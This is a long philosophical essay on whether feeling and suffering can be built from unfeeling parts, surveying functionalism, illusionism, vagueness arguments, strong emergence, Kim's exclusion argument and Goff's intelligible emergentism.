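In his 2017 post *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, Michael Johnson argued that this kind of disagreement shows that the view has failed. Tomasik had helped found the institute, which studied how to reduce suffering. Johnson belonged to the Qualia Research Institute, whose members assume that a precise mathematical object could represent each feeling. He accused Tomasik of inconsistency for treating suffering as supremely important while denying that there is an objective fact about what counts as suffering. He asked readers to imagine a campaign against "gnireffus" whose supporters said that nobody could tell objectively whether anything contained it.

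Max Daniel, the institute's executive director, replied that tables are supposed to have the same problem and nobody worries about them. One commenter answered that we would worry if people seriously debated which doubtful objects were tables. That seems right, because a vague category is harmless as long as little depends on its borderline cases, but for suffering those cases may include insects and software.

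Johnson also complained that a theory of consciousness should settle disagreements, and that Tomasik's can't. Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also thinks of the mind as computation, has written that he is confident that animals do not suffer, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson said that, on Tomasik's view, the two men can only appeal to their conflicting intuitions.

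Commenters sensibly replied that dualists and panpsychists also need a great deal of evidence about animals before they can say which ones feel, so no theory of mind settles such cases by itself. They also pointed out that a theory deserves no credit for quick, precise answers if the answers are wrong. But a dualist expects that evidence might show she is wrong about whether fish feel. If Tomasik is right, there may be nothing left for her to be wrong about once she knows how fish work. This difference counts against Tomasik's view only if there is a further fact about whether fish feel, so Johnson can't use it to show that there is one.

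Kaj Sotala, who worked at the institute, pointed out to Johnson in a comment that suffering could have an objective definition even if functionalism is true. If someone found out precisely what suffering does in a mind, a functionalist theory would give objective criteria for it. Whether something suffers could then be like whether an object can hold a person up, which doesn't depend on its users the way being a chair does. Tomasik replied that he saw "lots of free parameters", meaning choices about which kind of functionalism to adopt and how to treat strange cases.

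Johnson's most technical objection was that computation depends on an observer. Shaking a bag of popcorn moves the kernels through a long series of positions. Johnson argued that one could interpret the bag as simulating a person under torture, given a clever enough scheme for assigning meanings to those positions, while under another scheme it simulates nothing of the sort. If suffering is a matter of computation, whether the bag suffers seems to depend on who is interpreting it.

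The commenter Alex Mennen replied that in this case all the computing happens in the interpretation. To find the torture in the kernels, someone would have to work out the whole simulation first and then match each step to a position. Another commenter mentioned the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's test, under which a process contributes nothing to a computation if access to the process doesn't help anyone solve the problem faster. Tomasik had some doubts about how much the test excludes, since researchers have used waves in water to help process inputs. He also conceded that any rule against odd interpretations adds another arbitrary choice.

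The popcorn is still a poor model of a brain. When a hot pan makes someone pull her hand away, the nerve signals cause the movement, and if the pan had been cold, her hand would have stayed where it was. The kernels have no such pattern of causes and effects, however anyone labels them. Kim's definitions by causal role escape the objection because they use causes, not interpretations. As Tomasik says, though, the functionalist still has to decide which causes and effects matter.

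### Illusionism

Tomasik believes that tables exist, and he doesn't say that suffering is unreal. Some philosophers do reject (1), in the sense of suffering that involves feeling. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, distinguishes two forms of illusionism. Weak illusionists hold that feelings exist but are quite different from how they seem when we attend to them. For example, a pain might be an ordinary brain process but seem non-physical and immediately known. Strong illusionists hold that feelings only seem to exist, and only they reject (1). Kammerer prefers the strong form, though he thinks that every plausible physicalist theory has to include some of the weak form, and that in some theories the two differ only verbally.

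Strong illusionists agree that a person with a toothache has an inflamed tooth and active nerves, can't think about anything else, desperately wants the state to stop and believes that it feels awful. Keith Frankish, a leading defender of the view, calls the real states that we mistake for feelings "quasi-phenomenal". Illusionists deny only that there is something it is like to be in those states, in the sense that has puzzled philosophers. If they are right, scientists don't need the derivation that Levine and Chalmers thought impossible. They have to explain what the toothache does and why people are so sure it has a feel, and neither task requires particles that feel.

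The usual objection is that an illusion of pain would itself hurt. A traveller who sees a mirage still has the experience of seeming to see water, even though there is no water. With pain, the critics say, the experience is the thing in question. If it seems to me that I am in agony, then I am in agony, and no discovery about my brain could show otherwise.

Illusionists answer that "seems" can mean two things. It can mean that something feels a certain way, in which case an illusion of feeling is a feeling. But it can also mean only that a mind represents something as being so, which a mind can do without feeling anything. A blindfolded person who expects a hot iron may cry out that it burns when an ice cube touches her neck. For an instant she judges that she is in burning pain, though arguably she is not.

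The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, quoted by a commenter under Bensinger's post, imagines a machine that controls its own attention using a simplified model of it, as he thinks brains do. By some accident, the model depicts attention as a moray eel that darts around the world. The machine has no information except what the model contains, so if it could speak, it would claim that there is an eel. If the model instead depicted attention as a subtle, nonphysical inner essence, the machine would claim to be conscious.

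With these examples, illusionists can defend the consistency of their view. A system could insist that it had feelings, and believe it, without having any. That doesn't make it likely that people are such systems. Here the objection keeps most of its force, because Chalmers's reply to functionalists also applies to illusionists. He replied that each of us has the evidence of being in pain. Illusionists answer that a person under the illusion would be exactly as confident. That is true, but it gives a reason to doubt the confidence only to someone who already has a good reason to believe in the illusion. The objection is much less effective against weak illusionists, who accept that the toothache hurts and question only what people believe about its nature. But since they keep (1), they must give up one of the other four claims.

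### Whether it would still matter

In an earlier paper, *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), Kammerer argued that feeling probably has no special moral importance. On his view, being felt does not in itself make a pain much worse than the most similar state without any feeling. He assumed that minds are material and that introspection misrepresents feelings. If feelings don't exist, they can't make anything good or bad. If they exist but are very different from how they seem, our strongest reason for thinking that they matter, that pain strikes us directly as bad, comes from introspection, which misleads us about them. He thinks that his arguments also apply to Frankish's quasi-phenomenal states, so giving those states the importance that people used to give to feelings doesn't help.

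Leonard Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that introspection misleads us about only some things. People are very reliable at telling whether they are in pain or looking at a red tomato. The mistakes physicalists point to all concern the ultimate nature of feelings, such as the impression that they can't be physical. A person who hurts her foot makes a judgement more like "whatever this is, it is really bad", which assumes nothing about what pain is. Dung concludes that physicalism gives us no reason to distrust that judgement.

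Kammerer answers that people treat the badness of pain as beyond doubt, and that a source that makes systematic mistakes can't justify that much confidence. He compares two readers of the Bible who discover an error in it. The error should hardly trouble a reader who expected some truth mixed with mistakes, but it should destroy the confidence of one who thought every word infallible. He adds that the badness of pain probably seemed beyond doubt because we seemed to know our feelings directly, an impression he thinks is mistaken. He admits that it is hard to say exactly how much confidence we should lose.

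Dung and Kammerer are partly arguing about different claims. Dung defends the modest view that feeling sometimes matters in its own right, while Kammerer attacks the view that it matters in a way that nothing else does. Kammerer illustrates the difference by noting that men have rights, but that being male gives them no rights that women lack.

Dung also points out that agony is far worse than an unconscious reflex, that surgery is less bad under anaesthetic, and that we worry about unhappiness in patients who are awake but unable to move, but not in patients in a coma. These cases don't settle the dispute with Kammerer, because an unconscious patient lacks much more than the feel of pain. She also doesn't notice the injury, want anything to stop or dread the next cut. A fair test would compare a pain with a state that had all of those effects but no feel, and nobody has knowingly encountered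 such a state. Kammerer seems right that the cases leave open what makes conscious pain so important. But Dung is right on the more basic point that if pain turned out to be a physical process, we would have no reason to think it less bad.

Peter Carruthers had tried to separate suffering from feeling much earlier, and for a different reason. He held that a state feels like something only if the creature can form beliefs about that state. Few animals can do this, perhaps not even chimpanzees, so on his theory most animals feel nothing. He still thought they could deserve sympathy. In 1999 he proposed that the most basic harm is a frustrated desire, as when an animal wants to drink and believes it isn't drinking.

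*Suffering without Subjectivity* (Carruthers 2004) extended the idea to pain and grief by analogy with colour. A monkey sees that a fruit is red, believes that red fruit is ripe and reaches for it. On Carruthers's theory, the monkey can do all this without having any subjective experience of red. Male sticklebacks become enraged at the sight of red in the breeding season, so a creature may find a perceived colour attractive or repellent without reasoning about it. Carruthers suggested that pain is also a kind of perception, of a quality that seems to be located in part of one's own body. An animal could then find that quality repellent without feeling anything.

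This use of "suffering" is wider than the one in (1), which covers only states that feel bad. Carruthers's unfeeling animals create no puzzle about parts, since nobody doubts that unfeeling cells could make up an animal that avoids injury. His argument protected animals from the consequences of his own theory, and most people will find it easier to doubt the theory. According to Dung, Carruthers had adopted a different theory by 2020, on which a state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many systems at once. Dung adds that Carruthers had by then come to regard consciousness as irrelevant to our moral obligations.

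### Removing a chair gram by gram

Chairs also seem to differ from feelings in having borderline cases, and this difference doesn't depend on how people use chairs. If a carpenter shaves down a five-kilogram wooden chair one gram at a time, it is clearly a chair at the start, and eventually nothing is left. No single gram seems to make the difference, so there is presumably a stretch in the middle where the object is neither clearly a chair nor clearly not one. Most people don't think a hidden fact settles whether it is still a chair at that stage. A few philosophers believe that one exact gram does make the difference, though nobody could ever identify it.

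Suppose a surgeon removes the roughly 86 billion neurons in a woman's brain one at a time, while machines keep the remaining ones alive. She has a painful toothache at the start, and at the end no brain is left. Her *suffering* might well have borderline cases, because pain can weaken into discomfort with no sharp line between the two. It is harder to say whether there could be a borderline case of her feeling anything at all, because even a faint or confused ache is definitely a feeling. In a real borderline case, it would be neither true nor false that she felt anything, and many people can't make sense of that.

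This suggests an argument against treating feeling as a compound property:

- Feeling has no borderline cases.
- Every arrangement of brain cells that could plausibly be feeling does have borderline cases.
- So feeling is not any such arrangement.

Michael Antony, Jonathan Simon and Michael Tye have contributed to the case for sharp boundaries. Tye had long defended a physicalist theory of feeling, but in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) he concluded that a basic element of consciousness must already be present at the lowest level of nature. This conclusion brings him close to rejecting (4).

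The second premise is plausible for the theories that scientists have proposed so far, though nobody has shown that it holds for every possible theory. In the theory that Carruthers later adopted, for example, consciousness depends on how much information the brain brings together, how many systems can use it and how many long-range neurons carry it. Dung notes that all of these vary more or less continuously. But a property that depends on arrangement need not be vague. Having an even number of neurons is a perfectly sharp property, though a very implausible basis for feeling. Uranium is a better example of a small addition making a large difference, because adding a little to a lump can make it able to sustain a chain reaction, but even that change is steep and not perfectly sudden.

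The premise that feeling has no borderline cases depends mostly on what people can imagine. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that this is a poor test, because whenever we try to imagine what a borderline state is like, we imagine one that is definitely conscious. He also argues directly that borderline cases exist. If we line up living things from the simplest to ourselves, then either all of them are conscious, only human beings are, consciousness begins suddenly somewhere along the line, or some creatures in the middle are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious. He thinks the last option is the least bad, because the relevant differences between neighbouring creatures are so small. The same choice arises when people gradually wake up or develop from embryos.

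Schwitzgebel's reply to the appeal to imagination is convincing and leaves the premise with much weaker support. His positive argument is less decisive, because a panpsychist will accept that all living things are conscious, and someone who believes consciousness began suddenly can say that nature contains other sharp thresholds.

Schwitzgebel had earlier suggested defining consciousness through positive examples, such as dreams and vivid emotions, and negative ones, such as the release of growth hormone. He accepted that the category might have blurry edges. Tomasik expects them to be very blurry, because nearly all the examples come from humans. He compares applying the concept to other creatures to using a computer program trained to tell deciduous trees from evergreens to classify a dandelion. Any answer the program gave would be unreliable.

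### Too many candidates

The dandelion raises the problem that, with a strange creature, it may be unclear which property we were talking about. This differs from the ordinary vagueness of the shaved chair, where it is unclear whether enough of the chair remains. Kammerer supposes that every human feeling involves both the wide availability of information and a certain type of activity in the front of the brain. Because the two always occur together in us, nothing fixes which of them "feeling" refers to. A robot or a bird might have one without the other. Levine's aliens with hydraulic nerves raised the question of how anyone could find out whether such a creature feels, but Kammerer thinks there would be no fact to find out.

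He compares this with meeting identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves as Bob and never appear together. Someone who knows "Bob" is sure that he is one man and that he is definitely either in the room or not. But when only Ernest is in the room, there may be no answer to whether Bob is, however sure the person is that there must be one.

Dung replies that functionalists can avoid much of this, because they think the ordinary concept of consciousness already includes information about what consciousness does. For instance, most people would agree that a system which merely looked up every response in a giant table would not be conscious. Enough beliefs of this kind might single out one property. Kammerer doubts it, since the widely shared beliefs conflict. People tend to deny that Block's nation of message-senders would feel pain, which suggests that feeling depends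 on brain tissue. But they also tend to think they would go on feeling if someone gradually replaced their neurons with silicon parts that did the same work, which suggests that it depends on function. Kammerer's argument is the stronger one, but it is about what our word picks out. Someone who thinks that a bird either feels or doesn't can say that if our concept fails to settle the matter, that counts against physicalist accounts of the concept.

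Dung accepts that some cases of feeling will be borderline, but he expects few among actual creatures, because he thinks a good theory will identify a property that marks a real division in nature. He also thinks we can handle a few in ethics. If someone ought to give $10 a month to charity but is not obliged to give a million, there is presumably some amount in between where it is indeterminate whether she ought to give it. Any other basis for moral standing, such as having preferences or being rational, will have borderline cases too.

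If he and Schwitzgebel are right that feeling can have borderline cases, as chairs do, the compound view faces one less objection. That isn't positive evidence for the view, because even a strongly emergent feeling might begin gradually. Tomasik would then be right about some creatures, or some moments of waking up, because people who knew all the facts would still have to decide how to treat them. A person with a severe toothache would not be one of these borderline cases.

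If feeling can't be borderline, defenders of the compound view must find some perfectly sharp feature of the brain, accept that losing one particular neuron would take the woman from feeling something to feeling nothing, or adopt the minority view that all vague-looking boundaries are actually sharp. On that minority view, losing one particular gram would also stop the chair from being a chair, so the alleged difference between chairs and feelings disappears.

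Sharp boundaries would also cause trouble for people who reject the compound view. Dung reports Antony's claim that feeling must be vague on any theory, including a dualist one, that ties it to something more complex than basic physics. If a law of nature produces feeling whenever neurons are suitably arranged, the law has to specify exactly which arrangements are suitable. Someone who believes that a soul feels the toothache still has to say which neuron's loss would make the soul stop feeling it.

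## Strong emergence: what a genuinely new feeling would be

Someone who doubts that feeling could ever follow from facts about unfeeling particles can still deny that the particles feel. She can hold that a separate law of nature makes matter feel when it is arranged in certain ways, and that nobody could have worked out this law by studying matter in other arrangements. On this view, feeling is strongly emergent. Claim (5) is then false of feeling, but for a different reason than it is false of being a chair, because a chair's power to hold someone up follows from its parts and how they fit together.

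### Surprising but derivable

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways causes combine. Under "homopathic" laws, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, as when two people push a car in the same direction, but under "heteropathic" laws it isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Mill thought living beings involve heteropathic laws, which add to the basic laws of physics without replacing them. George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergence" for such ideas in 1875.

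Mill's distinction between effects that are sums of their parts' effects and effects that aren't is too weak to identify a new law for feeling. The frequency of an electronic oscillator isn't a sum, yet an engineer can calculate it from the parts. A stricter test is whether anyone could derive the property from the parts, however long it took.

Some derivations are very long. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes explain in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* that the philosopher Mark Bedau called a state of a system weakly emergent if we can predict it from the parts, but only by simulating every intermediate step. A favourite example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It has a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if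 exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Another pattern of five, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into simple repeating shapes. That number is hard to guess from the rules, but anyone can find it by applying them step by step.

*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) defines weak emergence more loosely, calling a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern its parts. Chalmers accepts that this depends partly on the observer. Strong emergence requires that nobody could deduce the truths about the whole from the truths about the parts, even in principle. Gliders are unexpected, but they follow from the rules and the starting pattern, so they are only weakly emergent.

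The phrase "in principle" can refer to a limit on what any general procedure can predict. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Nor can any single procedure determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever die out. Murialdo and colleagues base an argument for strong emergence on Turing's result. But the game's rules still fix every cell at every step, even in patterns whose fate no general procedure can predict, so no extra rule is needed. A feeling that was strongly emergent only in this sense would need no new law of nature. The important question about feeling is whether the parts and their laws leave something undetermined, and Turing's result doesn't show that they do.

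### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

C. D. Broad gave the classic definition of strong emergence, which he called "emergence", in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He considered wholes made of parts A, B and C that stand in a relation R. On his definition, a property characteristic of such wholes is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C alone and in other kinds of wholes.

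To show that our limited abilities aren't the only obstacle to such deductions, he imagined a "mathematical archangel" that can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry follows entirely from the behaviour of particles, the archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, that the resulting ammonia has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water. The archangel could even work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But it couldn't work out how ammonia smells, or that ammonia smells at all, unless it had smelled ammonia or someone had told it.

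Quantum mechanics later showed that Broad was wrong about silver chloride, but that doesn't affect his ammonia example, because there he grants that physics explains all of chemistry.

The example is still not conclusive, because the archangel doesn't know which molecules go with which smells and, having never smelled anything, may not have the concept of the smell. Identity theorists can therefore accept the archangel's failure and still say that the smell is a brain state. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, makes a similar reply to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room and then sees a ripe tomato. If experiences are physical, she argues, some physical facts may be knowable only by having the experiences, in which case Mary's physical knowledge was incomplete.

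A fairer test would let the archangel smell ammonia and have every human feeling, and then show it the nervous system of an unfamiliar animal. If feeling is strongly emergent, the archangel still couldn't work out from the cells what the animal feels, or whether it feels anything. It would also need to know a law connecting nervous systems with feelings. In this test, a failure couldn't be explained by the archangel lacking a concept. But nobody can run the test, and functionalists will say that the archangel could work out the animal's feelings from its nervous system.

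Broad called laws that connect one level of organisation with the next "trans-ordinal". Such a law states that things composed and arranged in a certain way have a certain property, and it does not follow from anything deeper. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and that it requires basic psychophysical laws connecting physical states with feelings. On his view, a duplicate of a person's brain would have the same feelings, but only because those laws hold, and in a world with different laws the same brain might feel nothing.

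### Two neighbours and an extra unit of force

An imaginary experiment shows what discovering a law that applies only to a certain arrangement would be like. A particle has two neighbours, both to its right. An experimenter removes one neighbour and finds that the other pulls the particle to the right with 3 units of force. She puts the first neighbour back, removes the second, and again measures 3 units, so she expects 6 when both are in place.

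This expectation is reasonable, but logic doesn't guarantee it. Broad's example is two taps running into a tank. Knowing how much water each tap delivers on its own doesn't tell us how much they deliver together. If both draw on one pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one runs hot and the other cold, the volume may change when the water mixes. We have to observe combinations to learn how effects combine, and people forget this about forces only because they have checked so many cases.

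Now suppose she measures 7 units. She gets this result every time the neighbours are in that arrangement, and the ordinary sum in every other arrangement she tries. She might propose a configurational law, a basic law that applies only when parts are arranged in a certain way. Under this law, two such neighbours in that arrangement would add an extra unit to the pull.

But there are other explanations. The neighbours might distort each other when they stand in that arrangement, so that each pulls with 3.5 units instead of 3. If a theory of what the neighbours are made of predicted this distortion, and she could confirm the theory in different kinds of experiments, the extra unit would follow from the parts. Broad accepted that such an explanation is always possible for the movements of matter. A law may seem emergent only because we don't know enough about the small parts or can't do the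 mathematics. The steady 7 would therefore be evidence for a configurational law, and stronger evidence as she ruled out rival theories, but not proof.

Even a confirmed configurational law would describe only how strongly things pull on each other. An extra unit of force would give us no reason to conclude that the three particles were in pain. Chalmers distinguishes emergent *behaviour*, such as this extra force, from emergent *qualities*, such as feelings, and a world could contain either without the other.

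Someone might also say that the extra unit isn't new, because each neighbour always had a hidden disposition to pull harder in the presence of the other. David Cooper said much the same about a lone electron's power to repel others. Philosophers call this the collapse objection because, if it works, the supposedly new power of the whole collapses into the powers of the parts.

The objection changes less than it seems to. Broad had already noticed that we can describe the case as "latent" properties in the parts or as a new law for the whole, and he thought the choice made little practical difference. Either way, the experimenter could learn about the extra unit only by examining that arrangement. Wilson replies that a power can be new relative to a particular list of basic forces. The extra pull is new relative to the forces already on the list, even though the parts trivially have it once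 the new force is added. The objection doesn't help Cooper either, because (5) requires a part that feels. Even if an electron has always been disposed to help produce a toothache in a suitable brain, it doesn't follow that the electron feels anything.

### Conditions for an emergent feeling

For a toothache to be strongly emergent, four things would have to be true:

- The toothache belongs to a whole, such as a brain or an animal.
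- None of the whole's smallest parts has it.
- It depends on the arrangement of the parts by a law of nature, so that it occurs whenever matter is arranged in that way.
- Nobody could derive it, even in principle, from the parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern the parts in other arrangements.

The first condition rules out a soul without parts that does the feeling. The third rules out feelings that come and go with no regular connection to the brain. The last distinguishes a toothache from a chair's power to hold someone up. Its final words are essential because, if the premises could include the law connecting brains with toothaches, anyone could derive the toothache from them, but only in the way that someone who has seen many chairs hold people up can predict that the next one will.

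Even a panpsychist could accept all four conditions. The particles might have tiny feelings, and a basic law might produce from them a toothache that nobody could have predicted. To keep (4) as well, an emergentist must add that the particles feel nothing.

The conditions also fail to exclude the identity theory, since it too denies that anyone could derive how the toothache feels. An emergentist therefore has to say that the toothache and the brain state are two things connected by the law, which is the main difference between the two views. Both can accept everything neuroscience discovers about which brain states go with which feelings, but the identity theorist holds that the toothache is the brain state, so no extra law is needed to produce it.

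### Feelings with and without powers

Wilson thinks definitions of emergence should mention what things can do rather than what people can deduce. The article *Emergence's Collapse Problem* gives two of her reasons.

Even if deduction always failed in cases of strong emergence, it would be better to define strong emergence by what it is in the world. According to *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, she also holds that deduction can fail for things everyone accepts as physical.

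Her own definitions use causal powers. A power is whatever a feature contributes to what a thing can bring about. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and it falls when dropped because it has mass. A toothache depends on brain activity occurring at the same time. It is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that the brain activity lacks. It is weakly emergent if it has some but not all of the brain activity's powers, and no others.

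Wilson uses thirst to show how a mental state could be distinct from the brain state underlying it by having fewer powers. If her thirst had involved a slightly different brain state, she would still have reached for her drink. Similarly, two slightly different brain states underlying a toothache might both send a hand to the jaw but look different on a scanner. The toothache has only the powers that matter to moving the hand, so it has fewer powers than either brain state.

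Wilson's definitions, which are about powers, classify some feelings differently from the definitions about deduction. Suppose a pain has only powers that the brain activity already has, but nobody could deduce from the brain how it feels. That pain is weakly emergent by Wilson's definition and strongly emergent by Chalmers's. A feeling with no powers would be strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition and not emergent at all by Wilson's.

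The view that feeling is strongly emergent has two versions. In one, the toothache itself helps to move the hand. In the other, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism, brain activity produces both the toothache and the movement, and the toothache produces nothing. Suppose, implausibly, that a faint ache accompanied the arrangement of the particle and its two neighbours. If the pull were 6 units, the ache would do nothing to the particle. If it were 7, the ache might supply the extra unit, or the arrangement might produce the ache and the extra unit separately. Measuring the force couldn't distinguish these two possibilities if the ache and the arrangement always went together.

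A drawback of the version without powers is that if toothaches cause nothing, they don't cause anyone to believe that they have a toothache. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, feelings would then seem irrelevant to explaining why people believe in them. Wilson rejects this version because she thinks that differences in how things feel affect what happens next. It seems that way to people with toothaches, but an epiphenomenalist will say that it would seem that way even if feelings caused nothing.

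### Whether a brute law would be a miracle

Strawson said that brute emergence would be a miracle. In *Mind Stuffed with Red Herrings*, Shani (2010) reports that other defenders of the view that matter feels find it hopelessly unintelligible. They object that it would produce something with no simpler forerunner in nature.

The emergentist can reply that explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists explain a great deal with a few basic laws, but they don't explain why those laws hold. If that doesn't make the laws miraculous, a further law about brains needn't be miraculous either. Broad wrote that a trans-ordinal law "is as good a law as any other". Once people have discovered it, they can use it to make predictions, suggest experiments and control what happens. Its one peculiarity is that people can't discover it until they have come across an example of the whole it applies to.

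Strong emergence need not be a miracle, because a law that produced the same feeling whenever the same arrangement occurred would be regular, and logic doesn't require basic laws to govern only small things. Timothy O'Connor, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, distinguishes *basic* ingredients of the world, which occur everywhere as building blocks, from *fundamental* ones, which don't consist in an arrangement of other things. This distinction helps remove the apparent contradiction in strong emergence, since a feeling could be fundamental without being basic. It could then depend on a brain without consisting of what the brain's cells do.

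But the laws would complicate the theory. Broad thought there must be at least as many of them as there are irreducibly different kinds of sensory quality, such as colour, smell and temperature. Even someone who knew which vibrations went with every other colour couldn't predict which shade went with the vibrations for sky-blue. There might therefore be separate laws for toothache, nausea and grief, and each would have to refer to an enormously complicated arrangement of cells. Nothing else that physicists treat as basic is this complicated. An emergentist may hope for one general law that connects the structure of brain activity with the structure of feeling, but nobody has found one.

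How much this matters depends on how simple we expect nature to be. Broad thought the appeal of a single set of laws for everything was largely aesthetic, though he admitted that scientists who looked for such laws had discovered a great deal. Their record is a good reason to keep looking for a derivation, but it doesn't show that there must be one.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's best-known objection applies to feelings that have effects. Wilson sets it out with six premises, given here for a toothache that makes a woman put her hand to her jaw:

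- Dependence: the toothache depends on what her brain is doing at the time.
- Reality: the toothache and the brain activity are both real.
- Efficacy: the toothache has effects, such as the movement of her hand.
- Distinctness: the toothache is not the brain activity.
- Causal closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- No overdetermination: events don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a window does when two stones hit it at once.

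Her hand's movement is a physical event, so by causal closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain activity. By efficacy, the toothache causes it too. Since the toothache and the brain activity are real and distinct, the movement has two causes, each apparently enough by itself. The same would be true whenever a pain moved anybody, which the last premise rules out. So at least one of the premises is false.

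The same problem arises if feelings affect only other states of mind. Suppose the toothache makes her want a painkiller. That desire depends on some later brain activity, which has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the earlier brain activity. The earlier activity already produces the desire by producing the later activity, so again there is nothing left for the toothache to cause.

Each premise has opponents. Dualists who believe in a separate soul reject dependence, eliminativists reject reality, epiphenomenalists reject efficacy, and Kim himself rejected distinctness for most mental states. He later expressed sympathy for epiphenomenalism about how experiences feel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

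Non-reductive physicalists, who think mental states are physical but not identical to brain states, reject the last premise. They say two causes needn't be separate, as two stones are. Wilson, defending her account of weak emergence, compares the case to a plane and its wheels, which both cause the runway to be touched. The runway is touched only once, and nobody worries about an extra cause. Likewise, if the toothache's powers are among the brain activity's powers, only one power moves the hand.

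This is a good reply for weakly emergent states, but someone who thinks toothaches have new powers can't use it, because a power that the brain activity lacks can't be one of the brain activity's powers. So a strong emergentist who thinks pain moves hands has to reject causal closure. She would say that the physical cause of the movement wasn't sufficient, just as two pulls of 3 units weren't sufficient for a pull of 7.

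Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong (2005) accept this. They hold that an emergent property gives a whole causal capacities beyond any sum of its small parts' capacities. Unlike Broad, who thought that the parts and their arrangement fix the emergent property at the same moment, they think the parts act together to cause it over time, and only when suitably organised. A toothache would then be a later effect of brain activity and would have effects of its own. This makes emergence look more like ordinary causation. But unless they also give up causal closure, the movement of the hand still has a sufficient physical cause, and the exclusion argument still applies.

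Someone can reject causal closure and still accept the equations of physics. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration but doesn't specify how many kinds of force there are, and Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics doesn't specify which energies go into it. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin pointed this out, but he also said there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for emergent forces.

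Wilson thinks this is overstated. She points out that physicists proposed the weak nuclear interaction after energy seemed to go missing when atomic nuclei decayed. A nucleus has parts, so she takes this as a precedent for new forces that appear only in complex things. It isn't a very good precedent, because muons also decay through the weak interaction, and they have no known parts. Physicists first noticed the interaction in whole nuclei and then traced it to the parts, and the same might happen with the experimenter's seventh unit.

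Wilson does not think philosophers have shown that feeling is strongly emergent. She thinks it is probably weakly emergent, because feelings are less specific than the brain states they depend on. Red is less specific than scarlet, and a scarlet thing is red without having any additional colour. Similarly, a pain might be a less specific feature that many slightly different brain states share. Douglas Ehring objected that there could be a completely specific pain, which no brain state could make more specific. Wilson answers that a pain may be completely specific in psychological terms and still allow further distinctions in neuroscientific terms.

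Wilson's account shows how a pain could have effects without breaking causal closure, but it is less clear that it explains how a pain feels. Scarlet and red are plainly both colours, whereas nobody can see how a toothache is a less specific version of what nerve cells do. Wilson holds that the feel of a pain is fully included in its powers, because a difference in feel changes what the pain causes. But the feel could change what the pain causes and still be more than a set of powers, and anyone who agrees with Levine will think that it is.

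### Intelligible emergentism

In *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*, Goff tries to keep the appeal of strong emergence without brute laws. He starts from the idea that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself. For example, physics explains an electron's negative charge in terms of what the electron attracts and repels. According to Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, matter's hidden nature involves either feeling or something else that produces feeling when suitably combined.

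Most Russellian monists think that a person's feelings consist of the hidden natures of her particles, as a table consists of planks. Goff thinks this is very implausible and may even be incoherent. We can say roughly how particles must be arranged for there to be a table. We could do the same for pain if "pain" just meant a state with a certain causal role, but Russellian monists deny that it does. Goff argues that if no description in other terms captures what it is for someone to be in pain, then the fact that someone is in pain is fundamental.

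Goff therefore proposes that the particles *cause* the person's feeling instead of composing it. The feeling is a further, fundamental thing, as it is for Broad. But someone who fully understood the hidden nature of the particles could work out, by reasoning alone, that the feeling would occur. Goff calls this view intelligible emergentism. One of his models is divine creation. If an all-powerful God wills a world to exist, it follows that one exists, even though the world isn't part of God or of the willing.

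This position doesn't quite fit the conditions for strong emergence. An ideal reasoner could derive the toothache from everything that is true of the parts, but not from their physical description alone. On this view, (4) is false if the hidden nature of particles includes feeling, and (5) is false if it includes only something that produces feeling. The complaint about miracles doesn't apply either, because nothing about the connection would be brute.

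Nobody knows the hidden nature from which the feeling is supposed to follow. Goff accepts that we seem able to conceive of all the particles' small feelings without the large one. If we can, the large one wouldn't follow from them. He thinks a special relation between the particles might supply the missing step. Until someone can say more about that relation, the view describes what a good explanation of feeling would be like but doesn't provide one.

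The exclusion argument comes up again at the level of particles. Goff has a neat answer to it at the level of whole brains. If the toothache is the inner nature of the firing of C-fibres, the two aren't rival causes of the hand's movement, because neuroscientists and the sufferer are describing one cause from outside and from inside. But he also says that the toothache is something over and above the particles. He concedes that if the particles' activity is enough to cause everything that physically happens, the toothache seems to have no causal role, though he doubts that anyone has a strong argument that it is enough.

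## One sufferer from many parts: simple subjects and feeling parts

Someone who doubts that a special law of nature produces toothaches can still keep claim (5), that a whole cannot feel unless some of its smallest parts feel, by rejecting (3) or (4). If the sufferer has no parts, (3) is false, and nobody has to explain how parts could form it. If the particles already feel something, (4) is false, and a whole that feels is consistent with (5).

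Samuel Clarke took the first option by holding that the soul is indivisible. The philosopher David Barnett reaches a similar conclusion but starts from a judgement nearly everyone makes about two people.

### Why a pair of people feels nothing

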